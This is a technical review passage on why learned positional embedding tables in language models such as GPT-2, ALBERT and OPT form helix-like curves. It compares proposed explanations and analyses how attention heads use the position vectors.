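Ravishankar and Søgaard (2021), in *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression*, trained small BERT models with 12 layers, one attention head and 64 columns. They trained some models only on English and others on English plus an artificial second language, made by replacing every English token with a new one. In several versions, the second language also had the word order of a real language, such as Finnish or Hindi.

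To measure how close a table was to sine and cosine waves, they used the property that a shift of k positions rotates every sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle. They took one stretch of the table and found the rotation or reflection T that best mapped the vectors at positions i + k back to those at positions i. Then they applied T to another stretch and calculated the error:

L = |p_j − T p_{j+k}|²

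The error is almost zero for the fixed 2017 table. The tables learned from English alone had relatively high errors, and the bilingual ones had lower errors. A few columns of one bilingual table, plotted over 32 positions, looked somewhat like sine waves. Google's multilingual BERT also had a lower error than its English counterpart, though the difference was smaller.

This comparison is some of the best evidence that the training text matters, because the architecture stays the same. But the error is not divided by the length of the vectors, so shorter vectors alone improve a table's score. The bilingual models may also have had more training steps, since each model went through its text 100 times and a second language adds text.

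### A separate table for position

In all the models described so far, position vectors and token vectors share the same columns. The May 2026 study *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* gave position 48 columns of its own and left 720 for the tokens. Its model has six layers and 512 positions. A comparison model has 720 columns in total and adds its position vectors to the token vectors in the usual way. Both models learned to fill in hidden words in about 22 billion tokens of web text.

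The two tables look very different:

| | Separate table | Ordinary added table |
|---|---|---|
| Columns for position | 48 | 720, shared with words |
| Variance in two components | 94.1% | 23.4% |
| Power of the leading components at low frequencies | 98.4% and 99.0% | Under 0.2% |

In the separate table, a third, high-frequency component accounts for another 2.3% of the variance. The two slow components are weak evidence of true waves, because any smooth sequence would tend to produce such low frequencies.

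The smaller number of columns explains little of the contrast. In a table of pure noise, two components would hold about 7% of the variance with 48 columns and about 1.3% with 720. In both trained tables they hold far more, so the ordinary table has structure too.

Besides giving position its own columns, the separate-table model adds a trained number for each range of distances directly to the attention scores. This gives it a second source of position information that the ordinary model lacks. Its final prediction also uses only the 720 word columns, so the position columns don't have to help predict words.

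The added distance numbers could explain the missing fast waves. In ALBERT base v2, the fastest wave accounts for most of the difference between neighbouring positions. Such a wave is less useful in a model that receives distances directly, and that model's table need only record the approximate place in the text. The study suggests that absolute position can be this simple when relative position is also available. A model with separate columns but no distance numbers would test this explanation.

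The study also plots the components of the position tables in BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The table in its separate-table model needs far fewer components than any of these, including ALBERT's, which is the most concentrated of those that Wennberg and Henter measured. But the separate-table model and the ordinary one score about the same on GLUE, averaging 0.78 and 0.79.

### Small models and other kinds of input

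The smallest model with a reported helix has two layers of attention and no feed-forward networks. According to *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, the inner product of two position vectors first falls with distance and then oscillates, as it does in GPT-2. The vectors are longest at the start of the text, and their length then becomes nearly constant. The plot of the embedding table shows only two components, which is enough to see the vectors wind but not to see them advance along an axis. The oscillation does not require a deep network or feed-forward layers.

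A larger model gave a less regular table. In *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, Halvdansson (2025) trained a language model with 89 million parameters, 12 layers and 256 positions on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Neighbouring rows of the trained table are clearly alike, but the three columns Halvdansson plotted do not look like sine waves, and the similarity map differs substantially from that of the fixed 2017 table.

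In Halvdansson's table, the entries at each position also roughly follow a bell curve, whereas in GPT-2 small a few dozen columns vary strongly and the rest stay near zero. His table is therefore a real example of what the smoothed-noise control would imitate.

Halvdansson saved the position embedding table repeatedly during two passes through the stories. As training went on, the embeddings became similar across greater distances and their entries grew larger. Smoothness therefore develops gradually. Waves might have appeared later, but the training run was too short to tell.

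In image models, the position embeddings have to represent a two-dimensional grid. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports that patches in the same row or column have similar position vectors, and that a sinusoidal pattern sometimes appears on larger grids. This structure is related to the helix in language models but isn't a helix itself, because patches that are neighbours in the image may be far apart in the sequence.

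The published evidence from protein models concerns patterns in hidden states rather than in position embeddings like GPT-2's. *Weird features in protein LLMs* maps the similarities between hidden states in ESM-C 300M, a model trained on protein sequences. The maps contain diagonal stripes, which repeat every seven amino acids in one protein. That protein consists mostly of alpha helices, which are coils in the physical molecule. The stripes change with the protein, whereas learned position embeddings are the same for every input.

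### Size, data and training settings

OpenAI's four GPT-2 models come closest to a test of size alone, although OpenAI tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each. The oscillation persists in all four, so increasing size does not remove it by itself. Its peaks move as size grows, and the helix weakens only in the largest model.

The OPT models are harder to interpret because their training settings change with size. The peak learning rate falls from 0.0006 for the model with 125 million parameters to 0.00012 for the one with 6.7 billion, and the batch size grows from 0.5 to 2 million tokens. Over the 300 billion tokens in Zhang and colleagues' schedule, the smaller model gets about 600,000 updates and the larger one about 150,000. The larger model's position embeddings therefore had fewer and smaller updates to form a pattern.

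The smallest OPT model is the clearest evidence that size alone does not determine whether the periodic pattern appears. It has 12 layers and 768 columns, like GPT-2 small, but lacks the pattern found in GPT-2 small. The two models differ in training text, table length and training settings, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero during training, is not a promising explanation either. OPT and Galactica both use a dropout rate of 10% inside the network and none on the embeddings. Their smallest models are also about the same size and have position tables of the same length, yet only Galactica's table is periodic. Galactica's models have no bias vectors, so periodicity does not depend on the query bias involved in GPT-2's attention sink. Dropout could still matter in combination with other settings, and none of these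 comparisons changes dropout alone.

The evidence on weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, comes from outside language. Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, trained small transformers on a four-by-four puzzle like Sudoku. They changed only the standard deviation of the random numbers initially in the position table. At 0.2, the trained table came close to the true layout of rows and columns, and the model solved 96% of new puzzles. At 2.0, the table stayed far from that layout and the model solved only 38%, even though it had mastered the training puzzles. Adding weight decay gave similar results.

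The initial scale could thus matter more than weight decay, but it probably does not explain the differences between language models. GPT-2's position table starts with a standard deviation of 0.01 and OPT's weights with 0.006, both well below 0.1, the smallest value in Ito and colleagues' main comparison. Their task also has only 16 positions, so their results are weak evidence about waves that span a thousand positions.

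Training length is a more likely cause. ALBERT's tables were closer to translation-invariant in the version trained for longer, although other settings also changed between versions. The neuroscience models, whose pattern is weak, were trained on only about 6.5 billion tokens, counting repeats. If they kept the settings in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), which describes an earlier set of such models, their peak learning rate was 0.00002, a thirtieth of the smallest OPT model's. Their tables may not have been trained long enough to develop strong waves. But the smallest OPT model had far more training and still lacks the pattern, so long training is not sufficient.

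Stanford CRFM saved more than 600 snapshots of each of its models' training runs. Measuring the position embeddings in every snapshot would show directly when the helix appears and whether its number of loops changes afterwards. Within one run, the architecture, data source and seed stay the same, and only the amount of training and the scheduled learning rate change.

Results from vision transformers suggest that training hyperparameters are as worth examining as training data. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* found that the pattern of similarity between position embeddings depends on these hyperparameters. The kind of position encoding made little difference to accuracy, which was between 64.0% and 64.3% for every kind tested and 61.4% with none. When many embedding tables work equally well, the details of training can determine which one the model learns.

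The table below lists the language models discussed here. "Similarity" means cosine similarity averaged by distance unless the entry says otherwise.

| Model | Size | Training data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 124M, 355M, 774M | Web pages | Three components; similarity | Clear helix; strong oscillation |
| gpt2-xl (OpenAI) | 1.5B | Web pages | Three components; similarity | Weak helix; strong oscillation |
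| GPT-2 (Stanford), five models | 124M or 355M | OpenWebText | Three components | Shakier helix with more loops |
| OPT | 350M | General text | Similarity | Periodic, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B | General text | Similarity | Mainly a decline |
| Galactica | 125M, 1.3B | Scientific text | Similarity | Periodic |
| Galactica | 6.7B | Scientific text | Similarity | Close to a steady decline |
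| CodeParrot | 110M | Python code | Similarity | Periodic, unlike GPT-2 small |
| CodeParrot | 1.5B | Python code | Similarity | Unlike CodeParrot 110M and gpt2-xl |
| GPT-2, three token orders | 124M | Neuroscience papers | Similarity | Weak decline to about 450 tokens, then below zero and back |
| Small BERT | 12 layers, 64 columns | English, with or without a second language | Error after a fitted rotation | Closer to sine waves with two languages |
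| Encoder with separate table | 6 layers, 48 position columns | Web pages | Two components | 94.1% of variance, slow |
| Encoder with ordinary table | 6 layers, 720 columns | Web pages | Two components | 23.4% of variance, fast |
| Attention-only model | 2 layers | Not reported | Two components; inner products | Winding curve; decline, then oscillation |
| Halvdansson's model | 89M | TinyStories | Single columns; similarity map | Smooth, without a clear sine wave |

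## Why training might produce a helix

Yedidia described the helix as unexplained in 2023, and its cause is still unproven. Three proposed explanations start from the limited length of position vectors, the statistics of text, and the different words typical of each position. The first two give reasons for the position embeddings to form a smooth curve, but none of the three predicts how many turns GPT-2's curve makes.

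### Why a line would have to bend

The simplest arrangement would put the position embeddings on a straight line. In the discussion under *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, one reader suggested that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens, because the same rotation works from every position. Yedidia asked why a line wouldn't work as well. On a line, the same shift works from every position, so the need to look back a fixed distance does not by itself favour a helix.

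One reply was that a line is just a helix that doesn't curve, so it would be a great coincidence if training found exactly that one. Another reader gave a stronger reason, which is length. Suppose that neighbouring position vectors must be at least a distance δ apart, and that all the vectors must stay close to the origin. A line of 1,024 positions centred on the origin reaches out to about 512δ. If the positions instead go around a circle f times, the radius is

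r ≈ nδ / (2πf)

With n = 1,024, this gives 163δ for one turn and 41δ for four turns. A path that goes around the circle several times needs another dimension to keep the turns apart, which makes it a coil.

This explanation only works if something in training keeps the vectors short. Weight decay would do that, but OpenAI never released GPT-2's training code, so we can't check the code for it. The reader who raised the point about length suspected LayerNorm, which might remove information about position if it were stored in a vector's length.

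LayerNorm does not quite do that, because it rescales the sum of token vector and position vector. Let w be the length of the part of that sum at right angles to the line, and let each position lie c further along the line, counting from the middle. One step from position i then turns the normalised vector by an angle of about

c w / (w² + c²i²)

If position embeddings lie along a straight line, positions far from its middle become hard to tell apart, though they remain distinct. Where the position part is three times as long as the token vector, a step along the line turns the combined vector only a tenth as far as it does in the middle. If the positions instead lie on a circle around the origin, in a plane at right angles to the token vector, every step turns the combined vector by the same angle.

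### Near-constant length and the square-root formula

Gibson gives a second reason why LayerNorm might favour vectors of equal length. LayerNorm divides the token's part of the sum by a number that depends on the position too, so the same word looks stronger or weaker at different places in the text. If token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular and every position vector has about the same length C, the total length is

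|t + p_i| ≈ √(|t|² + |p_i|²) ≈ √(|t|² + C²)

If all position vectors have the same length, a token's share of the sum's length is the same at every position. Suppose a token vector has length 4, a number chosen for illustration. If every position vector has length 3, the sum has length 5 and the token's share is 80% everywhere. If the position vectors grew along a line from 0 to 12, the token's share would fall from 100% at the start to 32% at the end. These figures treat token and position vectors as perpendicular, which is close enough here. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.15, the highest Gibson found between a token and a position vector, the first sum would have length 5.35 instead of 5.

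Gibson found that the lengths are stable after the first 100 positions in GPT-2 small, medium and large, as they should be if the argument is right. The early positions are a problem for the argument because they also pass through LayerNorm but vary more in length. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports the same pattern and tentatively suggests that the early positions may be trained more often.

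Stable length is also weak evidence for LayerNorm as the cause. In any translation-invariant table, p_i · p_i has the same value for every i, so all the vectors have the same length whatever produced the invariance. Gibson proposed a better test but did not run it. If a model tracks the sentence number in its hidden states, the vectors for different sentence numbers should also have nearly equal lengths, because LayerNorm acts on them in the same way.

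Position embeddings of equal length lie on a sphere, so they cannot form a strict helix. In three dimensions, the only curves on a sphere that look the same from every point on them are circles. A curve of this kind that never repeats needs at least two rotation pairs, and therefore four dimensions. If the bounded-length argument is right, GPT-2's curve should be a sum of rotation pairs that only looks like a helix in three dimensions.

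The largest gap in this explanation is that random vectors can also be short and well separated. GPT-2's position table starts with random rows of length 0.28 that are about 0.39 apart, so it meets both requirements before training. For a curve to form, something must also make neighbouring vectors similar.

### Similar neighbours in few dimensions

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, show what happens when that requirement is added and dimensions are scarce. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, counts the characters in a line of text to decide where to break it. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's hidden states after the second layer. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages, and the first three traced a twisting curve that resembles a helix.

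The paper's toy model has vectors of length 1 arranged around a circle. Each is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to those farther away, which is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. When only the five strongest directions are kept, the similarity between two vectors falls below zero as the vectors get farther apart around the circle, then rises again. The paper calls this ringing.

The arithmetic is simple in the extreme case where all five directions are equally strong. They carry a constant, a wave of one turn and a wave of two turns, so two points separated by an angle θ have a similarity of

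(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

For 150 points in the toy model, similarity falls from 1 to −0.25 at a distance of about 44, then rises to 0.20 at a distance of 75. GPT-2's position vectors also become less similar with distance and then more similar again. They too have limited room, because the token vectors take up most of the 768 dimensions. The toy model therefore gives a plausible cause for the oscillation. However, Gurnee and colleagues studied character counts, which Claude 3.5 Haiku computes from the text. They did not analyse position tables, which are fixed sets of weights.

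The toy model keeps the slowest waves in order, without gaps, so it does not explain ALBERT base v2's peaks at 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns. The original requirement that neighbouring vectors stay apart may explain them better. Suppose a table has only four rotation pairs, all with the same radius. Over 512 positions, frequencies of 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns put neighbouring vectors about nine times as far apart as frequencies of 1, 2, 3 and 4 do, with vectors of the same length. Widely spaced frequencies therefore separate neighbours well when vector length and the number of dimensions are limited. ALBERT has only 128 dimensions for words and positions together, fewer than GPT-2. This calculation shows which table would be useful, but nobody has shown that training selects tables for this reason.

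### Symmetry in the statistics of text

A different explanation starts from the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, set out to explain why language models represent the months as a circle and historical years as a curved line. They work with word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models such as word2vec learn from how often words occur near each other. If P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij is the frequency with which i and j occur together, the relevant table is

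M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry is positive when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the principal components of the learned vectors are the table's top eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The new assumption is a symmetry in how often words occur together. January and February occur together about as often as November and December, so the matrix entry for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are. Karkada and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the vectors for evenly spaced words on a closed circle are sums of rotation pairs. The proof goes from a circulant matrix to Fourier waves, as it does for Gram matrices. The radius of each pair comes from the Fourier transform of the function that relates co-occurrence to distance.

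They found that an exponential function, exp(−Δ/σ), describes months and years well. Here Δ is the distance between two words on a scale where the whole range has length 2, and σ sets how quickly the association fades. In a large set of words, the amplitude of wave number n is proportional to

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

On a circle, k_n = πn, so wave n makes exactly n full turns and has both a sine and a cosine. The amplitude always falls as the frequency rises.

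Years do not wrap around, and neither do positions in a text. For a line with two ends, the amplitude formula stays the same but the frequencies change. The components alternate between sines and cosines, each with its own frequency, and the number of turns is no longer whole. For odd n, the frequency has to satisfy

k_n = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σk_n)

and a similar equation holds for even n. The number of turns over the whole line is k_n/π. If the association falls to 37% over half the length of the line (σ = 1), the equations give these values:

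| Component | Turns | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 9% |
| 4 | 2.02 | 6% |

The turns are close to the 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 of a random walk, and as σ grows they approach those numbers exactly.

The predictions match vectors trained on Wikipedia and roughly match the hidden states of large language models. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the table, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", depend on the season, and their associations with the months were enough to restore the circle. Associations with number words, which have no season, did not restore it.

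*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory from shifts along a line or grid to other kinds of symmetry, such as the rotations of a sphere. It tested the extension on months, on the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, and on the names of stars and other objects in the sky. For the chords, the predicted and actual vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.98. The extension is about word embeddings, and it does not help much with positions because it requires symmetries that map the whole set onto itself. The result for a line with two ends is a closer match for GPT-2, since shifting every position one place along would move position 1,023 off the end.

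### Applying the result to positions

No one has proved that the result holds for position tables, and the analogy with word vectors fails at its first step. Word vectors get their shape from how often two words occur together, but every full training window contains all 1,024 positions, so positions 5 and 6 occur together exactly as often as positions 5 and 900.

For positions, a natural replacement for co-occurrence is how well the token at one position helps to predict the token at another. If training windows start at arbitrary places in the text, this depends only on the distance between the two positions, apart from chance. The symmetry should therefore be more exact for positions than for months. The theory still lacks a proof that training a transformer turns this statistic into position vectors in the way that word2vec turns co-occurrence into word vectors. It also doesn't account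 for the causal mask, which treats early and late positions differently.

Even if we accept the analogy and assume that predictive value fades exponentially with distance, the predicted fast waves are far weaker than those in ALBERT base v2. On a circle, if σ is large, a wave with n turns has 1/n² of the variance of the one-turn wave, so the 5-turn wave would have 4%, the 15-turn wave 0.4% and the 49-turn wave 0.04%.

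A smaller σ strengthens the fast waves, but it also strengthens the waves between them. With an exponential function, σ changes how steeply variance declines from slow waves to fast ones, but no value of σ leaves gaps. For the 49-turn wave to have half the variance of the one-turn wave, the association would have to fade to 37% within about 1.7 tokens. Every whole number of turns from 1 to 49 would then be strong, which would take 98 components, whereas ALBERT base v2 uses about ten.

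The prediction also fits GPT-2 small poorly. For any σ, the first three components on a line with two ends make fewer than two turns each, which is too few if the helix makes three or four. It better fits tables without strong waves, such as those of the larger OPT models.

The circle theorem allows other functions of distance, and some would reproduce ALBERT's peaks, but they would have to oscillate with periods of about 102, 34 and 10 tokens. It is hard to see why, averaged over all kinds of text, a word would be more useful for predicting a word 34 places away than one 17 places away. Choosing a function because it has the right peaks would also not explain them, since they would have been assumed from the start.

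The models trained on shuffled neuroscience papers are further evidence against the analogy. Shuffling breaks the link between distance and predictive value, yet Luo and Love describe the same weak decline in similarity as for unshuffled text. However, these models lack GPT-2's strong waves, so the result is relevant to why neighbouring positions become similar but may not help explain the helix.

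A general pressure towards smoothness might be enough to produce a helix, even without exact symmetry. Kamai, Bronstein and Perets (2026), in *Inducing Fourier Geometry*, trained a network to represent stars from six astronomical surveys and added a penalty that pulled together stars of similar temperature and surface gravity. In theory, the smoothest way to arrange points with a fixed amount of spread is along the slowest sine waves, so waves can emerge without being specified in the penalty. With the penalty, the leading components along temperature changed sign one, two, three and four times, and distance explained 92% of the variation in the Gram matrix. Without it, the components did not follow this order, and distance explained 63%. When they shuffled temperature and gravity among the stars, the figure fell to 39%.

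GPT-2's training has no such penalty, but neighbouring positions do nearly the same job, so their vectors may receive similar updates. That would make the vectors vary smoothly with position, even without word statistics. Kamai and colleagues also found that the theory's exact frequencies did not hold in their data, where similarity followed a Gaussian curve instead of an exponential one. So an approximate symmetry might still explain the shape of a table that misses the predicted frequencies. However, a Gaussian does not solve the problem of ALBERT's gaps, because its fast waves die away even more quickly.

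### Copying the distances between word distributions

Cirrincione proposed a theory specifically for position tables in April 2026. It consists of a theorem that training gives every position a different vector and a method for constructing the table that best reflects which words are typical of each position.

The theorem has three conditions. The average token vector must differ between any two positions. Swapping two positions must increase the training error. And the matrix M, which combines the query and key weights, must not reduce the difference between two average token vectors to zero. If two positions shared a position vector at the lowest possible error, these conditions would give their vectors different gradients. Moving the vectors in opposite directions would then lower the error further, which is impossible, so the two positions must have different vectors.

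The proof also assumes that the error grows without limit as the position vectors get larger. This fails with LayerNorm. If all the position vectors become very large, LayerNorm scales them back down and the error levels off, so it may have no minimum unless weight decay is added. Even where the theorem holds, it implies little about the table's shape, since a table of random noise also has distinct rows.

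Cirrincione's experiments on BERT base illustrate how weak the conclusion is. One model started from Google's trained weights and another from random weights. Both were then trained for three passes over SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, to classify sentiment. The smallest distance between any two of the 128 position vectors changed by less than 1%, staying at about 0.35 in the pre-trained model and 0.70 in the randomly initialized one. The vectors remained distinct, as expected, since random vectors of BERT's size are about 0.78 apart on average before any training.

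The recipe makes a more specific claim. Let μ_i(v) be the share of texts that have token v at position i. The Hellinger distance between two positions is

d_H(i, j) = √( Σ_v (√μ_i(v) − √μ_j(v))² )

The distance between the word distributions at two positions is zero when every word is equally common at both, and √2 when the positions have no words in common. In Cirrincione's view, the distances between ideal position vectors match these distances, and a standard method called multidimensional scaling computes such vectors. When the distance between word distributions depends only on |i − j|, the method gives approximately sine and cosine waves. Cirrincione takes this as a justification of the fixed 2017 table. The result justifies waves in general, but not that table's specific frequencies or equal radii.

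The distance formula gives the ordinary straight-line distance between vectors with entries √μ_i(v), so n positions always fit exactly into at most n − 1 dimensions. This contradicts Cirrincione's statement that an exact copy of the distances is usually impossible because the space of probability distributions is curved. In the experiments, the computed vectors reproduce the distances perfectly on both real datasets. Only a table with more positions than columns, such as GPT-2 small's, could have too few dimensions for an exact copy.

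The comparison with what BERT learned is mixed. One test compares two positions with a third and counts how often the nearer position has the more distant vector. With random vectors, this would happen about half the time.

| Position vectors | Nearer position has the more distant vector | Correlation with word-distribution distances |
|---|---|---|
| Multidimensional scaling | 22.0% | 1.000 |
| BERT, pre-trained | 25.4% | 0.168 |
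| BERT, from random weights | 48.2% | 0.036 |

Pre-trained BERT clearly places neighbouring positions close together. But the distances between its position embeddings have a correlation of only 0.168 with the distances between the word distributions at those positions in SST-2, which accounts for less than 3% of their variation. Something other than the typical words at each position probably made neighbours similar. The test is not entirely fair, because Google did not pre-train BERT on SST-2, and the typical words at each position would have been different in its training text.

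### Text cut at arbitrary points

Cirrincione's conditions are reasonable for separate sentences, which tend to start and end with particular kinds of words, but much less reasonable for GPT-2. Language models of this type usually train on long streams of text cut into fixed-length windows, regardless of where a sentence or document begins. All positions then have the same word distribution apart from chance, so "the" is as likely to appear at position 10 as at position 700.

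Cutting the text at random makes the average token vectors at different positions almost exactly equal, although Cirrincione writes that this never happens in natural language. The first condition of the theorem then fails, so the theorem makes no prediction for GPT-2, even though the model's position vectors are plainly distinct.

The consequence is worse for the recipe, because all the Hellinger distances are zero and the ideal table puts every position at the same point. In a finite sample, chance would make the distances nonzero but all about the same size. The best copy would be a set of points equally far apart, with no curve through them. So a theory based on the words at single positions can't explain GPT-2's helix if OpenAI cut its text in the usual way.

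One could repair the theory by using pairs of positions instead. Even when every position has the same typical words, the tokens at positions 10 and 11 predict each other better than those at positions 10 and 700. How well two tokens predict each other depends only on the distance between them, so the repaired theory relies on the symmetry argument, which has trouble explaining ALBERT's frequencies.

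### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions about retraining the same model with one thing changed. The symmetry column is for the case where predictive value fades smoothly with distance, except where noted.

| Change in training | Bounded length | Symmetry in the text | Typical words at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No LayerNorm and no weight decay | Longer vectors on a straighter curve | Same waves | Same shape |
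| Window twice as long | About twice as many turns | About the same number of turns | Depends on the words at the new positions |
| Windows start at the beginning of documents | Little change | Little change away from the start | Structure appears near the start |
| Artificial text in which tokens repeat every 50 places | Little change | A strong wave with a period of 50 | No change |

Varying the length of the window may be the most useful way to test these explanations. If vectors have a fixed maximum length and neighbours a fixed spacing, then by the formula for the radius, doubling the number of positions doubles the number of turns, and the period in tokens stays the same. If the waves instead come from a smooth decline in predictive value, each leading component keeps roughly the same number of turns when the window doubles, so its period doubles. Halvdansson's model has a window of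 only 256 tokens and shows no clear sine waves, but results from a single window length can't distinguish the two explanations.

The results of removing LayerNorm would be harder to interpret, because deep networks often train badly without it, and that alone might change the position table. A milder test would apply LayerNorm to the token vectors before adding the position vectors, and skip it in the first attention layer. This would weaken the pressure on length but not remove it, because the later layers would still use LayerNorm. The small model with two attention layers also has a helix, so a test could use a network shallow enough to train without LayerNorm.

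Any of these experiments needs to start from a training recipe that reliably produces a helix. Removing LayerNorm from one of the neuroscience models, for example, would not show how LayerNorm affects the helix, because those models don't form one to begin with. Each condition would also need several random seeds, because no published comparison yet shows how much the number of turns varies when only the seed changes.

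## What the network does with the helix

The network can use the helix only through the matrices that multiply the position vectors. Rotation pairs would let an attention head find the token a fixed number of places back from any position. GPT-2 small seems to rely more on the simpler fact that a short stretch of the curve is nearly straight and points towards later tokens.

### Finding the token N places back

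Measure every position vector from the centre of the curve, m. In the plane of rotation pair k, position i then lies at the angle ω_k i, and moving back N tokens means turning by −Nω_k. As in the fixed 2017 table, this angle does not depend on i, so one matrix R_N works for every position:

p_{i−N} − m = R_N (p_i − m)

The four waves in ALBERT base v2 make 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over 512 positions, so their step angles are 0.70, 3.5, 10.5 and 34.5 degrees. R_1 moves back one token by turning the four planes by these angles. R_10 moves back ten tokens by turning them by 7, 35, 105 and 345 degrees, whether it starts at position 20 or position 500.

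An attention head can apply such a rotation because it compares positions through M, the product of its query and key matrices. Suppose that M turns pair k by −Nω_k and multiplies it by a strength b_k. Leaving out LayerNorm and the centre m, the position part of the score of token i for token j is proportional to

Σ_k b_k a_k² cos(ω_k (i − N − j))

Every cosine equals 1 at j = i − N, so the score is highest there. Queries and keys in GPT-2 each have 64 numbers, which leaves room for 32 pairs. The formula also assumes that each circle keeps the same radius along the table. Gibson's measurements make this plausible for GPT-2 only after the first 100 positions.

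A head can attend to the previous position without a helix. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small trained transformer in which the scores between position vectors are largest just below the diagonal, so each position attends to the one before it. If the position vectors are perpendicular, a head can store each link between a position and its predecessor separately, but each link uses one dimension. GPT-2's 1,023 links would not fit exactly into a head's 64 dimensions, while a rotation needs two dimensions per sine-cosine pair, however long the text is.

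### Blunt peaks and steep slopes

A rotation gives the target token the highest score, but on a slow wave its neighbours score almost as highly. If the radius and the strength are both 1, the target scores 1 − cos ω_k higher than the token next to it. This difference is small when ω_k is small because a cosine is nearly flat around its peak.

The sides of a cosine are much steeper. A head can use them if M turns each pair forward by a quarter turn, so that the query points along the tangent of the curve instead of towards a point on it. The score for token j is then

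sin(ω_k (j − i))

This is zero at the current token and changes by sin ω_k from there to the next position.

| Turns | Step per token | Lead of the peak, 1 − cos ω | Change along the tangent, sin ω | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70° | 0.00008 | 0.012 | 163 |
| 5 | 3.5° | 0.0019 | 0.061 | 33 |
| 15 | 10.5° | 0.017 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 49 | 34.5° | 0.18 | 0.57 | 3.2 |

The slower the wave, the more a head gains by using its slope rather than its peak. ALBERT base v2 has a fast wave, which may be why some of its first-layer heads, whose scores are close to Toeplitz, can peak at the previous or next token. GPT-2 small's main coil is slower. If it turns once in about 300 tokens, as its attention scores suggest, it turns 1.2 degrees per token. The wave then falls by only 0.0002 from its peak to the next token, but changes by 0.021 per token where it is steepest.

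Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights, so a token needs a score 2.3 higher than its neighbour's to get ten times the attention. On the 300-token coil, a head reading the peak would have to multiply its scores by about 10,500 to produce that difference, compared with about 110 for a head reading the slope. Large multipliers are a problem because token vectors have a component along the position directions. That component is multiplied by the same factor, so the head may attend to the wrong token.

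With this slope, the score keeps rising for a quarter of a turn beyond the current token, so on the 300-token coil it peaks 75 tokens later. This would favor later tokens over the current one, but the causal mask removes them, so among the nearby tokens that remain, the latest have the highest scores.

The sine also peaks three quarters of a turn back, 225 tokens before the current one, so a head that used only a circle would also attend to tokens around that distance. A helix also advances along its axis, which lets the head add a score that rises steadily towards later tokens. If this steady rise supplies at least 18% of the total slope at the current position, no earlier token can outscore the current one.

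### A ramp and a wave in the first layer

GPT-2 small's first layer contains both ingredients. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) calculates that layer's attention scores from the weights, including LayerNorm, and splits each score into six terms. Two of these terms depend on the position vectors, and the token vectors affect them only through LayerNorm's divisor.

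One position-dependent term in the attention score comes from the query bias, which also contributes to the attention sink at position 0. Except at the ends of the position embedding table, this term rises steadily with the position of the earlier token. The other term, p_i M p_jᵀ, compares the two tokens' position vectors. It oscillates, but it is also high for nearby tokens.

Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms for a current token at position 500 and applied the softmax. The resulting attention weights are concentrated on the nearest tokens, and the wave almost disappears. The repeated peaks of the helix therefore have little effect in this layer. They look more like a by-product, which the ramp outweighs, than a way of attending to tokens 300 places back.

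The ramp shows that some direction in the position table rises fairly steadily. This doesn't prove that the helix contains a true linear drift, since several slow waves can add up to nearly a straight line.

On real web text, head 7 attends to nearby tokens much as the calculation predicts, but head 1 does not, because it strongly favours earlier copies of the current token. Head 1's scores for matching tokens reach about 100, while the scores from comparing position vectors stay between about −40 and 0. A head's position scores can therefore be a poor predictor of what the head does.

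The same study supports the idea that training never reached the last row of the table. Kamoda and colleagues found that the entries in row 1,023 vary far less than those in other rows. The row's position scores, calculated without LayerNorm, are flat and close to zero, while those of the four rows before it nearly coincide. Kamoda and colleagues, too, suspect that the model had no 1,025th token to predict.

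### Averaging neighbouring position vectors

In August 2023, Yedidia tested how precise GPT-2 small's position vectors need to be, by replacing them with averages over groups of neighbours. Groups of 5, 10 or 20 hardly changed the output, and performance started to break down only with groups of around 50 to 100. In one test, the model had to repeat two words in order. It still gave the correct first word a probability of over 99%, although most neighbouring tokens had identical position vectors.

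The main previous-token heads, which attend mostly to the token just before the current one, also behaved as before. They cannot be finding that token by rotating the original position vector back one step, because that rotation would give all ten positions in a group the same score.

The missing precision comes from the causal mask. According to Yedidia, heads in early layers attend broadly to earlier tokens and write the result into the hidden states. Each token has a slightly different set of earlier tokens, so the result changes from token to token.

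A simplified case shows how this could smooth an averaged table. According to *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, most first-layer heads attend only to about the previous 30 tokens. If one of them takes a plain average of the last 30 position vectors, each new token adds one vector to the average and removes the oldest, so the average moves at every step, even while the table repeats the same vector ten times.

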